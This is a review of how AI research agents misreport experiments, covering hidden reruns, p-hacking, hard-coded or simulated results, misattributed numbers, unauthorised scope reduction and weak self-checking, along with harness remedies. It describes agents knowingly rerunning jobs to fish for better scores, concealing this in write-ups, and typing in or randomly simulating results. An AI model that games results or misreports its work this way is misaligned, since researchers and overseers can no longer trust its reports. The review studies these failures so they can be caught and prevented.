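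The inversion test supports the claim that the systems' selection steps favour high test scores. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* relays Shah's broader claim that the agents ran an experiment several times, reported the best outcome and hid the rest. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously".

### InnovationEval

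Agents in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI, launched the extra runs on their own initiative, whereas the software in the inversion test prompted for a choice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) describes the early evidence as a "no", and Owen and Bye (2026) give the details in a summary with the same title.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong baseline, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Post-training is the further training of a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

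When the agents struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset, which inflates results more than the other choice described above. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol didn't mention them.

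Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed this selection. Fable 5's technique produced no gain. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, and counting only the part of the method that the task's rules allowed, it achieved 15%. The drop therefore reflects the slower training as well as the selection.

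Owen and Bye report that both agents' transcripts show they knew the reruns would falsely raise their scores. They leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The evaluation covered only two agents on one task, so it can't show how common the practice is. Agents don't always do it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had people read the raw model calls and all the committed code behind two agent-written papers, and reports no evidence of hidden or misrepresented experiments, although some collaborators objected that an agent had settled on a negative result too early.

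### Choosing among analyses

An agent that analyses existing data can select in the same way without training anything. It can change which people it includes, which outcome it measures or which statistical model it fits, then report the version with the smallest p-value. *Inference after coding agents* gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test fixed in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. An agent picking the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

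The agents were asked for a compelling finding, which encouraged this search, so the rates would probably be lower under a neutral prompt. But GPT-6-Luna still favored significant results when it explicitly tried to restrain its search. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

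*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a much weaker effect when two agents were told to choose, from among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both changes could be due to chance. The instruction mainly changed the verdicts of one agent, which treated similar estimates as stronger support for the hypothesis, so an agent can favour a conclusion without searching for a better number.

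Readers can seldom detect this kind of selection from the finished paper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas explored different sets of analyses, and many of their final reports passed a methodological review. Luo and colleagues built an automated reviewer that, from the paper alone, caught 32% of projects with selective reporting and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. With the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

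### Failed, abandoned and unlaunched runs

A paper can also mislead by leaving out runs that never produced a final score. Suppose six of ten runs of a new method finish, with an average accuracy of 86%. In the other four, training diverges (the error grows instead of shrinking), and the resulting models score 50%, no better than a coin flip. If the paper reports only the finished runs, the new method appears to beat a baseline that reliably scores 85%. Over all ten runs, it averages 71.6%, and anyone who uses it has a 40% chance of getting a useless model.

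Stopping weak runs early is a sensible way to save compute while tuning, but it biases an average over seeds. If an agent stops the worse half of its runs midway, and the ranking at that point matches the final one, the surviving runs average about 0.8 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that is a false gain of almost half a point. The spread among the survivors also shrinks to about 0.36 points, which makes the inflated average look unusually precise.

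Planned runs that never start are harder to find, because a trace log records only what the agent did. Finding them requires a list of planned runs that the agent didn't derive from its own launch script, as Claude Fable 5's completion checker, described earlier, did. The missing run may be the one that would have weakened the claim, such as a harder dataset or a test with the new component removed.

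Comparing the numbers of runs planned, started, finished and reported exposes most of these gaps. Suppose a plan covers two methods, four datasets and three seeds, or 24 runs. According to the log, 21 started and 18 finished, but the paper's averages include only 12. Three runs never started, three failed, and six have scores that the paper omits. Those six need the most explanation, because the agent could see their results when it left them out. Other warning signs are seed numbers that differ from the plan, such as 3, 11 and 17 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and a results table whose columns come from different runs.

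### When an agent may leave out a run

Leaving out a run is legitimate if the reason has nothing to do with its score and the same rule applies to the baseline.

| Reason | May the average exclude the run? | What the paper should state |
|---|---|---|
| The machine failed for reasons unrelated to the method | Yes, if the agent repeats the run with the same seed and settings | Number of runs and the fault |
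| The code had a bug | Yes, if the agent discards every run with the bug, including the high-scoring ones | The bug and the number of discarded runs |
| It was a small trial or part of the tuning | Yes | Number of trials and the rule for choosing the winner |
| Training diverged, ran out of memory or hit the time limit | No, if the method's own demands caused it | Failure rate beside the average of the finished runs |
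| The score was low | No | All the scores |

If an agent looks for bugs only after a disappointing score, it may discard low-scoring runs for real faults while keeping high-scoring runs with the same faults. The average of the remaining runs is then too high, even though each exclusion was justified.

A paper may report the best run if the selection is disclosed. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for agents' capacity to innovate, gives the best score of three runs and marks any configuration in which all three failed. Readers can allow for a stated rule, but it still favours systems whose scores vary more. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so two systems that both average 80 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 points, would score about 80.4 and 81.7. The rule also hides unreliability, since a system that fails half the time would still get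 a score in seven out of eight configurations.

### Separating the choice from the final test

The simplest remedy is to choose the run with the best validation score and test only that run. Its validation score will be too high, but most of the luck that raised it doesn't carry over to the test set. Some of it can, because a network with lucky starting weights may be better on both sets. The test score is then accurate for that network but too high for the method in general. To compare methods, the agent should report the average over all seeds, or give the baseline the same number of runs and the same selection rule.

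A harness that withholds the test score is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to look at it. The harness can keep the test labels outside the agent's workspace and return one score after the agent has named its final version. This would also have prevented the behaviour in the inversion test, because the selection step would have had no test scores to use.

Readers also need a ledger of all runs. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* kept append-only records, including the plans, a timeline of events, and each claim with its evidence and a note of whether it was exploratory. One script regenerated all the reported numbers without calling a language model. Large projects can keep such records too. In the twelve-week study described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. But a ledger built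 from reported numbers omits any run that nobody reported. To capture those runs, the harness has to write an entry when each run starts, before there is a score, and add the outcome even if the run crashes.

A plan written beforehand should state the number of runs, the selection rule and the acceptable reasons for excluding a run. In studies with human participants, researchers can register a plan before the data exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this safeguard fails when the instrument is a language model, because a researcher can run the analysis at any time and revise it repeatedly. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. Research agents create the same problem, since an agent can finish a short experiment before writing its plan. A date inside the plan file proves little, so the harness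 should store a copy of the plan before it allows the first run.

It may be possible to correct a p-value after an agent has chosen its analysis. The method in *Inference after coding agents* resets the agent and replays it many times on random parts of the data. It measures how often the agent chooses the same analysis, first across all replays and then across only those where the result looks at least as favourable as the original. It multiplies the reported p-value by the ratio of the second rate to the first. If the agent chooses the analysis in 30% of all replays but in 60% of the favourable ones, the ratio is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. The correction requires many extra agent runs and assumes that the agent chooses analyses in a stable way. It also doesn't account for selection by a person who reads the result, changes the prompt and starts the agent again.

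## Writing up the numbers: invented, misattributed and contradicted results

Once an agent has chosen which runs to report, it has to put their results into the text and tables of a paper. A reported number can be wrong in four ways:

- No run produced it. Zhang and colleagues inspected a paper by Kimi Code on adapting image models to new conditions. The paper reports how much the model forgets and how accurately it identifies the type of change in its data, but the files contain no code or logs for either analysis.
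- The code contains the number or simulates it. A paper submitted to the Agents4Science conference reports that its method, BiCA, succeeds 85.5% of the time. The script never counts successes, and instead draws numbers at random around 0.85.
- The number is real but belongs to another experiment. In one paper from *Into the Unknown*, the agent credits its own method with a fidelity (closeness to the correct quantum state) of 0.9992. The result files give that value for the baseline.
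- The agent's own log gives a different value. A FARS paper reports a gain of about 10 percentage points, while its results file records 2.2.

A number can belong to more than one of these categories. If an agent reports a standard deviation as an average, the number is misattributed and also contradicts the average in the log. The FARS figure, a gain of 10 points, contradicts its log and also has no source, since no result file in the repository supports it.

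### The 80% figure from MLR-Bench

The best-known early measurement comes from May 2025, when *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of cases, or eight of the ten tasks tested. The researchers hand-picked ten tasks suited to experiments from the benchmark's 201, and Claude Code attempted each one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, assessed the work with access to the code and logs. In eight tasks, they noted that the results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a completed experiment.

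With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The two judges also disagreed sharply when they scored the soundness of ten papers from each of two systems. Gemini's average score was 5.0 out of 10 for the AI Scientist v2 and 2.0 for MLR-Agent, while Claude's averages were 2.4 and 5.6. Deciding whether an experiment ran is easier than scoring its soundness, but the disagreement is a reason to look for other evidence.

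One human reviewer objected that a paper reported 0.65 for a random-sampling result that should have been close to 0.5. Another noticed unrealistic values of R², which measures how much of the variation in the data a model explains. The log for that paper showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

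In a follow-up on ten tasks, human annotators checked the evidence behind AI judges' suspicions about papers by MLR-Agent and the AI Scientist v2. The annotators confirmed faked results in more than half of MLR-Agent's papers and almost all of the AI Scientist v2's. They reviewed only these suspicions, so they could remove false alarms but not add cases the judges had missed.

The later FabScore audit found fabricated claims in only half of the MLR-Agent papers it checked, so the 80% figure is a rough estimate even for 2025 and poor evidence about current agents.

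### Hard-coded and simulated results

Chen and colleagues had a Claude model summarise the most common reasons for each of FabScore's three types of fabrication (data, experiment and result) and then assign the 1,479 fabricated claims to those reasons. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Type | Reason | Share of type | Claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (99 claims) | Mock data in place of the real data | 64.6% | 64 |
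| | Dataset name wrong or non-existent | 21.2% | 21 |
| | Data values conflict with the data files | 14.1% | 14 |
| Experiment (1,174 claims) | Simulated or hard-coded values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% | 524 |
| | Formula or metric gives wrong values | 24.0% | 282 |
| | Steps or their order differ from the description | 18.8% | 221 |
| | Model or dataset unavailable | 3.8% | 45 |
| | Bug in the code | 3.5% | 41 |
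| Result (206 claims) | Conflict with stored logs or files | 85.9% | 177 |
| | Conflict with a rerun | 10.2% | 21 |
| | Mathematically impossible value | 2.9% | 6 |

The percentages for the three leading reasons look similar, but the counts differ widely. Mock data (the undisclosed synthetic datasets discussed earlier) account for only about 64 claims, while simulated or hard-coded values account for about 524, more than a third of all the fabricated claims.

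The same model flagged the claims and assigned these reasons, and no human checked the reasons. The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. When human experts checked 30 papers, they moved 18 claims from "result" to "experiment". In those cases, the pipeline had detected a conflict with the logs but missed a deeper fault in the code.

The BiCA paper shows how a simulated result works. It defines the success rate as the share of episodes that reach the goal within a step limit, and reports 85.5 ± 4.5%. In outline, with a made-up spread and number of draws, the script does this:

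```python
base_success_rate = 0.85
rates = base_success_rate + np.random.normal(0, 0.05, size=20)
print(rates.mean(), rates.std())
```

The script never runs an episode. It draws random scores around 0.85, a number the agent typed in. The draws produce a believable error bar, and a new seed changes the result slightly, as it would in a real experiment, so rerunning the script seems to confirm the result. Extra seeds only bring the average closer to 0.85. The score doesn't depend on BiCA, so replacing it with a useless method would leave the score unchanged.

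A genuine simulation that counted successful episodes could have returned 30%. In the BiCA script, the agent fixed the answer beforehand.

Another conference paper claims a 15–30% relative improvement in F1 score on real datasets, especially for short bursts of unusual activity in a network. Its repository contains no comparison with the baselines on any real dataset. The code lists fixed scores (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65) under the label "Our Method" and includes a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". Chen and colleagues classify this as data fabrication because mock data replace the real datasets, although the scores are also hard-coded.

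The Kimi Code paper with the two missing analyses also reports simulated results. Zhang and colleagues found that its code stores target values for each benchmark and generates the results of individual runs by sampling randomly around them. The published results match the stored targets almost exactly.

Hard-coding and simulation are concentrated in certain sources. The next table splits the fabrication rates given earlier by type, as a share of all claims from each source:

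| Source | Data | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| MLR-Agent | 13.6% | 34.5% | 2.8% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 0.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1.7% | 47.7% | 4.2% |
| FARS | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

More than half of the "experiment" claims come from the 27 rejected conference papers. Nearly three quarters of the data cases come from MLR-Agent. The AI Scientist has none, probably because its templates came with fixed datasets. In the FARS papers, every fabricated claim was a wrongly reported result.

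### Numbers that contradict the log

A conflict with a stored log is the easiest of the four errors to demonstrate, because the log contains the value the paper should have reported. The FARS paper reports a change of about 10 points in the true-positive rate (the share of real cases that a detector catches), which is roughly 4.5 times the change recorded in the log.

Agents can also misreport the size of an experiment. Zhang and colleagues describe a Claude Code paper on compilers that claims an evaluation on 87 benchmarks, although the files support only 20. The researchers suggest that agents may inflate their claims when experiments turn out weak.

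Contradictions remained common in papers by newer agents. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found that 11 to 14 of the 15 papers by each of six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, reported numbers that conflicted with the recorded evidence. It found such conflicts in five papers by Claude Opus 5.5, three by GPT-5.6-Sol and none by GPT-6-Astra.

When two reported values contradict each other, either one may be wrong. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, reruns the experiment and updates the paper, but the new run fails to overwrite the old results file. The paper then gives the right number and the file gives an outdated one. File dates and the trace log can usually show which value is wrong. A conflict between the paper and a rerun is weaker evidence of a reporting error than a conflict with a stored log, since different hardware or seeds can change a result.

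A reader can detect a few errors without the log. For example, an accuracy of 85.5% on 50 test items is impossible because each item is worth two percentage points.

Agents can also report their results correctly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent supplied a single script that reproduced all the results, although the repository around it was disorganised. The agents first made more marketable claims, then withdrew them and reported negative results. Seven of 11 survey respondents had expected cherry-picking or similar selection of results.

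### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked whether agents mostly invent numbers or misplace real ones. They began with the 540 gradings from *Into the Unknown*, of which 450 ended in an integrity failure. Papers most often failed the criteria that compared them with the work they reported. They failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the described method and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values.

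The researchers also labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, because a failed criterion doesn't show where an unsupported number came from. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity in the paper | 158 |
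| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) occurred somewhere in the files. The share falls to 81% after correcting for the sample, which deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed. The raw counts also make agents' reporting look better than it is, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all reported numbers is traceable.

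The labels seem fairly reliable, although both annotators belonged to the research team. The second annotator, who did not see the first one's labels, agreed on 45 of 48 numbers, up from 41 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the first round was, if anything, too generous to the agents.

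The misplaced numbers follow a few patterns:

| Error | What the paper reports | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Error of 0.045 for the new method | Standard deviation (0.0453) of a different ablation run |
| Wrong method | Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | Final fidelity (0.99920) of the baseline |
| Wrong average | Mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
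| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for a control that uses raw input | Mean error (0.1437) of a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | A quantum circuit needs 1.57 times as many two-qubit gates | A timing line that reads 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | Encoder result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

These mistakes can reverse a conclusion. An agent that gives its own method the baseline's fidelity may report success when the method did worse.

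The last row shows why searching the agent's files for a number is a poor test of whether it is traceable. The paper states that an encoder "obtains" 0.1000. That value matches 24 entries in the files, but none of them is the reported result, and the best match is a setting in a training profile. Round values such as 0.1 are common settings, so matches are easy to find. An entropy of 0.8749 bits, from the same set of labelled numbers, matches only two entries. One is named `half_chain_entropy_bits` and has the value 0.87487, which rounds to the reported figure. The annotators labelled this number traceable because the entry's name identifies the quantity in the sentence.

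Less obvious values also match by accident when there are enough files. Suppose a paper gives a score between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, so that about 1,000 values are possible, and the files contain 2,000 numbers spread evenly over that range. The chance that an arbitrary score matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000 ≈ 86%

With four decimal places, the chance of a match falls to about 18%. Matches are more likely in real files because the numbers cluster. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files.

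This weakens the case that most unsupported numbers are misattributed. If an agent invents a plausible value, that value will usually occur somewhere in its files, and the annotators would then label it "wrong source" under their definition. The 1.57 seconds in the timing line may well be a chance match of this kind. The baseline's fidelity and the swapped standard deviation look much more like copying errors, because the matching entries come from closely related runs. Four in five unsupported numbers do exist in the files, but agents may have copied a smaller share than that from the wrong place.

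Good records of each run don't prevent misattribution. Many projects use an experiment tracker, software that stores the settings, code version and scores of every run. Ding and colleagues point out that these records can show that a run is repeatable, but not that the paper reports that run or that the score came from the stated data split.

### Why hard-coding is common in one audit and rare in another

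Chen and colleagues attribute about 524 claims to simulated or hard-coded values. This is compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that only two of 135 papers had hard-coded results, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3.

One reason is that FabScore counts each table cell as a claim, and a single script with typed-in scores can fill a whole table. Based on the share of papers with any fabricated claim, the 524 claims come from at most 66 papers, an average of at least about eight per paper.

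The categories also differ. This table shows where each kind of wrong number would normally end up:

| Kind of number | FabScore | *Into the Unknown* | *Beyond fabrication* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run produced it | Unverifiable, if the code is missing | Untraceable number or false claim of completed work | Not found, or wrong source if the value matches another entry |
| Hard-coded or simulated | Experiment fabrication, or data fabrication for mock data | Hard-coded result, or mismatch between paper and code | Traceable, if the script saved the value under the right name |
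| Misattributed | Result fabrication | Number that contradicts the evidence | Wrong source |
| Contradicted by the log | Result fabrication | Number that contradicts the evidence | Wrong source or not found |

FabScore's largest category covers any simulated part of an experiment. In *Into the Unknown*, a judge could record the same fault as a mismatch between paper and code, the most common failure there, so the two papers with hard-coded results are a minimum count of this fault.

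The agents probably behaved differently too. The papers in FabScore, apart from those by FARS, date from 2024 and 2025, whereas Lee and colleagues tested agents that were at the frontier in August 2026. Those agents had the original code, no time limit and a clear rule on traceability, so they had less need to fake an experiment that they couldn't run. The FARS papers contain no hard-coding, which also suggests that newer systems do less of it. But the practice didn't end in 2025, since the Kimi Code paper with stored target values dates from early 2026. Nobody has applied both audits to the same papers, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the agents and how much from the definitions.

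### What "not found" does not prove

Only six of the 256 labelled numbers had no match that could explain them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone don't justify calling any of the six fabricated. Some are quoted from earlier literature, others appear to be quantities the agent calculated while writing and never saved, and some have no candidate source.

A correct number can be missing from the files for ordinary reasons. If a paper reports that accuracy rose by 3.7 points, the files may contain 88.4% and 92.1% but not the difference. The agent may have converted seconds to hours, deleted a temporary file or printed a result without saving it. The value may also be in a database or binary file that a text search can't read. A reader can check a difference or a unit conversion with arithmetic, but replacing a result from a deleted file usually requires a new run.

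An incomplete public release doesn't show that an experiment never took place, because the missing files may still exist elsewhere. A log that shows the program crashing before it produced any results is much stronger evidence, as in the MLR-Bench paper with the unrealistic R² values. So is code that contains the reported scores, or a complete working directory that holds neither code nor output for the analysis.

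Six numbers are also too few for a good estimate of how often agents invent results. They make up 11% of the 53 unsupported numbers, but the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 23%, even before allowing for the unequal sampling. All of them come from one benchmark, in which the agents knew that numbers had to be traceable. The share could be much higher for agents without that rule.

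## Why agents make these errors and which run set-ups reduce them

Most of the evidence on why agents make these errors comes from trace logs. For example, a log may show that a training script crashed and that the agent then typed in results. This order of events suggests that the crash led to the error, but testing whether the error would have happened anyway requires an experiment that changes one part of the set-up, and researchers have run few of these.

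### Failing code, missing data and complex ideas

When agents can't fix a failure, they often substitute something easier. PRBench agents typed in data after their simulations failed, and the AI Scientist invented datasets when its plan didn't name one. The best evidence that failure causes the substitution comes from Jr. AI Scientist. Even though its writing agent was forbidden to invent ablation studies, it kept doing so until it had enough real results to report.

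Agents can replace a method in the same way. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report from the AI lab Lossfunk, follows four machine-learning ideas through a pipeline of six Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, with Claude Code writing the programs and papers. One idea required a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. When training timed out, the agent simplified the planner until only a basic actor-critic was left, which is a standard method for learning by trial and error. In another project, one mistake in a baseline led the agent to abandon the main idea.

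Three of the four ideas failed, and all three required the agent to train complex models or coordinate several learning agents. The fourth only required sampling a language model's answers and measuring how much they varied, so the agent could recover from its mistakes, and the Agents4Science conference accepted the resulting paper. Four ideas from different fields make a weak comparison, but *From Reproduction to Replication* supports the same explanation. It found that agents succeeded less often as researchers deleted more functions from the same kind of working program.

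The Lossfunk report lists six recurring failure patterns:

- **Bias towards training data.** Claude Code kept using outdated commands and unmaintained packages, even when told to use newer ones.
- **Implementation drift.** Agents simplified the method when they met a technical obstacle, as with the planner.
- **Lost context.** Agents forgot earlier decisions and settings during long projects.
- **Overexcitement.** Agents announced success on the basis of an error of exactly zero or a dummy reward signal.
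- **Lack of domain knowledge.** One agent went on to test its hypothesis although the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks.
- **Lack of scientific taste.** Agents chose hypotheses too simple to support a conclusion and ran experiments with a single seed.

Lossfunk observed these patterns but did not count them or test what caused them, and the models date from 2025.

### Rewards for success

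The language model's training and the harness that decides which of its outputs to keep can both reward an agent for success. Lossfunk suggests that training on human feedback rewards models for being agreeable and helpful instead of sceptical, which would explain the agents' overexcitement. This is a guess, and testing it would require versions of one model trained with different rewards.

The evidence about harnesses is better. In the inversion test described earlier, Luo and colleagues changed only the test scores, and the systems' choices shifted towards the candidates with higher scores.

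The audit in *ScientistOne* found a related fault in the AI Scientist v2, whose writing stage received summaries of all four experimental stages, including ablations. In four of the seven papers whose scores the auditors couldn't confirm, it reported the score of an ablation run instead of the final solution's. One paper gave 25.39 when the final solution scored 22.79. Another of the four gave a score about 5% too low, so the errors may come partly from mixing up results and not only from favoring high scores.

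### Information lost between steps

A research project can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, so the agent has to reread its files. In the Lossfunk projects, agents ran baselines with settings that differed from the plan. One agent wrote a paper without opening the early project files, and its draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

In other systems, the writing agent never receives the information. AutoResearchClaw, one of the systems in the *ScientistOne* audit, has 23 stages, and it writes code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23. The writing agent sees records about the experiments but not the solution's logic, so it makes up a plausible method. Twelve of the system's 15 papers, including the STAR paper discussed earlier, described a different algorithm from the one in the code.

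Small changes during coding can also mean that a result no longer tests the intended claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) calls this "claim drift" and gives the example of a planned addition to a model that becomes a replacement. Suppose the plan is to add a memory module to a network, but the agent replaces an existing layer with it. A two-point gain is then the effect of the replacement, but the agent's paper may still credit it to the addition.

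### Three behaviours in 64 trajectories

To find out why agents did so badly on *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues read the full logs of 64 runs, chosen at random from 105. They identified three behaviours, which can occur in the same run:

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient self-verification | Treats a limited check as proof that a broader requirement is met, or accepts a result despite contrary evidence | 58 (91%) |
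| Insufficient backtracking | Notices an unmet requirement, then documents it or carries on instead of fixing it | 34 (53%) |
| Self-directed scope reduction | Substitutes fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal without permission | 21 (33%) |

Lenient checking is so common that it could have contributed to almost every failure. But none of the 135 papers met all the benchmark's conditions, so there were no fully successful runs to compare with the failures. If successful agents also check their work leniently, lenient checking matters less than its frequency suggests.

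Scope reduction probably explains only some of the mismatches between papers and code. It occurred in a third of the inspected runs, but two thirds of all the papers had a mismatch. If the inspected runs are representative, scope reduction can explain at most half of the mismatched papers.

Insufficient backtracking mainly causes weak results, and an agent that backtracks too little can still report those results honestly. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the losses to the baseline described earlier and a missed target for learning from few samples. It then wrote the paper around those results and checked that its records were complete. A harness could push the agent to keep trying, but this might encourage other errors. The agents in InnovationEval, for example, reran nearly identical experiments in search of a better score.

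### The checker that reported 41 of 41

The missing runs in Claude Fable 5's project, mentioned earlier, show how a self-check can inherit the mistake it is supposed to catch. Because the agent built its completion checker from its launch script, both left out the same four runs. With the four planned kernel families (types of mathematical function) and settings 6 and 7, the logic amounts to this:

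```python
planned  = {(k, n) for k in kernels for n in (6, 7)}   # 8 runs
launched = {(k, 7) for k in kernels}                   # 4 runs

launched - finished   # the agent's check: nothing missing
planned - finished    # a check against the plan: 4 runs missing
```

All 41 runs on the checker's list had finished. The check could detect a crashed run or a deleted file, but not a run that the launch script had left out.

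The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews. If five independent reviews each have a 50% chance of missing a gap, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. But five reviews that use the same incomplete list will all miss a gap the list doesn't cover, however careful the agent is.

The *ScientistOne* audit found a similar mistake. AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1, because it had computed its own internal measure and presented it as the benchmark score. It used the same measure for the baseline, which got 1,537,927.99, so the comparison looked consistent and only the benchmark's own evaluator could expose the error.

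Such outside checks are rare. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that automate the whole research loop and looked for an externally validated check inside the loop. They found one, in a system that predates language-model agents. They also cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

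### More time and more agents

A shortage of time does not seem to explain these errors. *Into the Unknown* set no time limit, and agents that ran longer did not always write better papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run took 19.5 hours and its papers met 65% of the integrity criteria, while GPT-5.6-Sol's median run took 2.9 hours and its papers met 89%.

Lee and colleagues measured the relationship between run length and score with Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if longer runs tend to score higher. When they compared different agents on the same problem, D was −0.31 for integrity (95% interval −0.45 to −0.17), so the slower agent's paper had the lower integrity score in about two thirds of the pairs, ignoring ties. This is mostly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

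A comparison of one agent's papers on different problems gave a D of −0.02, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so a long run does not indicate a reliable paper. But agents may spend longer on harder problems, which could hide a benefit of extra time. Measuring that benefit would require giving the same agent different time limits on the same problem.

Adding agents can lead to less checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager and eight coders, with each coder responsible for one part of the program.

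With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the complete system was safe. When they saw a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

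Srinivasan and colleagues studied software and consulting tasks. A program that misses sepsis cases to save money also reflects a choice between goals, as well as a lack of checking. Still, research systems often divide work in the same way. One agent may write the code well and another may write the paper well, while neither checks that the paper matches the code. Dividing the work doesn't make errors inevitable. FARS also uses separate agents, and its papers had the fewest fabricated claims in the FabScore audit.

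### Remedies tested against a comparison

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested remedies, typically with about 30 runs of each set-up on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most effective set-up combined a written safety specification, shared with every coder, with a safety lead who had authority to change any file. The researchers also ran single agents with extra safety instructions to separate the effect of the team's structure from that of a reminder. A research team could give one agent similar authority to keep the plan, code and paper consistent, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this.

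A harness can also reject claims that lack evidence. Ruiying Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built a harness that does this with two gates. Before any code runs, the first gate checks that the agent has specified which files and measurements would demonstrate success. Afterwards, the second gate queries an experiment tracker to confirm that the run finished, the files exist and any required scores are within the stated range.

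Chen tried three set-ups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight short computing tasks:

| Set-up | Result on eight tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agent to criticise its own work | Success claimed on 8, none verified | 24 minutes |
| Check after the run only | 2 failed the check for missing evidence | 28 minutes |
| Checks before and after the run | 7 verified, 1 blocked before it ran | 26 minutes |

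The first row may overstate how often the agent with prompts alone made false claims. That agent didn't have to log any evidence, so a task it had completed properly could still count as a false claim. The second row is also misleading, because Chen counts the two failures as hallucinations even though the gate blocked both. The first gate therefore mainly prevented wasted runs, and the second was enough to keep those false claims out of the report.

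Chen ran each set-up once, arguing that repeats are unnecessary because a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent may log its work on one attempt and not on the next, so eight tasks give only a rough idea of how much the gates help. The gates also don't check whether the science is right. The BiCA script that drew success rates around 0.85 would pass both gates if it saved its output under the required name.

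ScientistOne, the research system from the paper of the same name, goes further by linking each claim to its source while it writes. The process has four steps:

1. The system drafts an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag for its source, such as a line in the experiment log.
2. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair baselines.
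3. The system removes or corrects unsupported claims and writes the paper from the revised outline.
4. A final verifier compares the paper's claims with their sources again and blocks the draft if serious problems remain.

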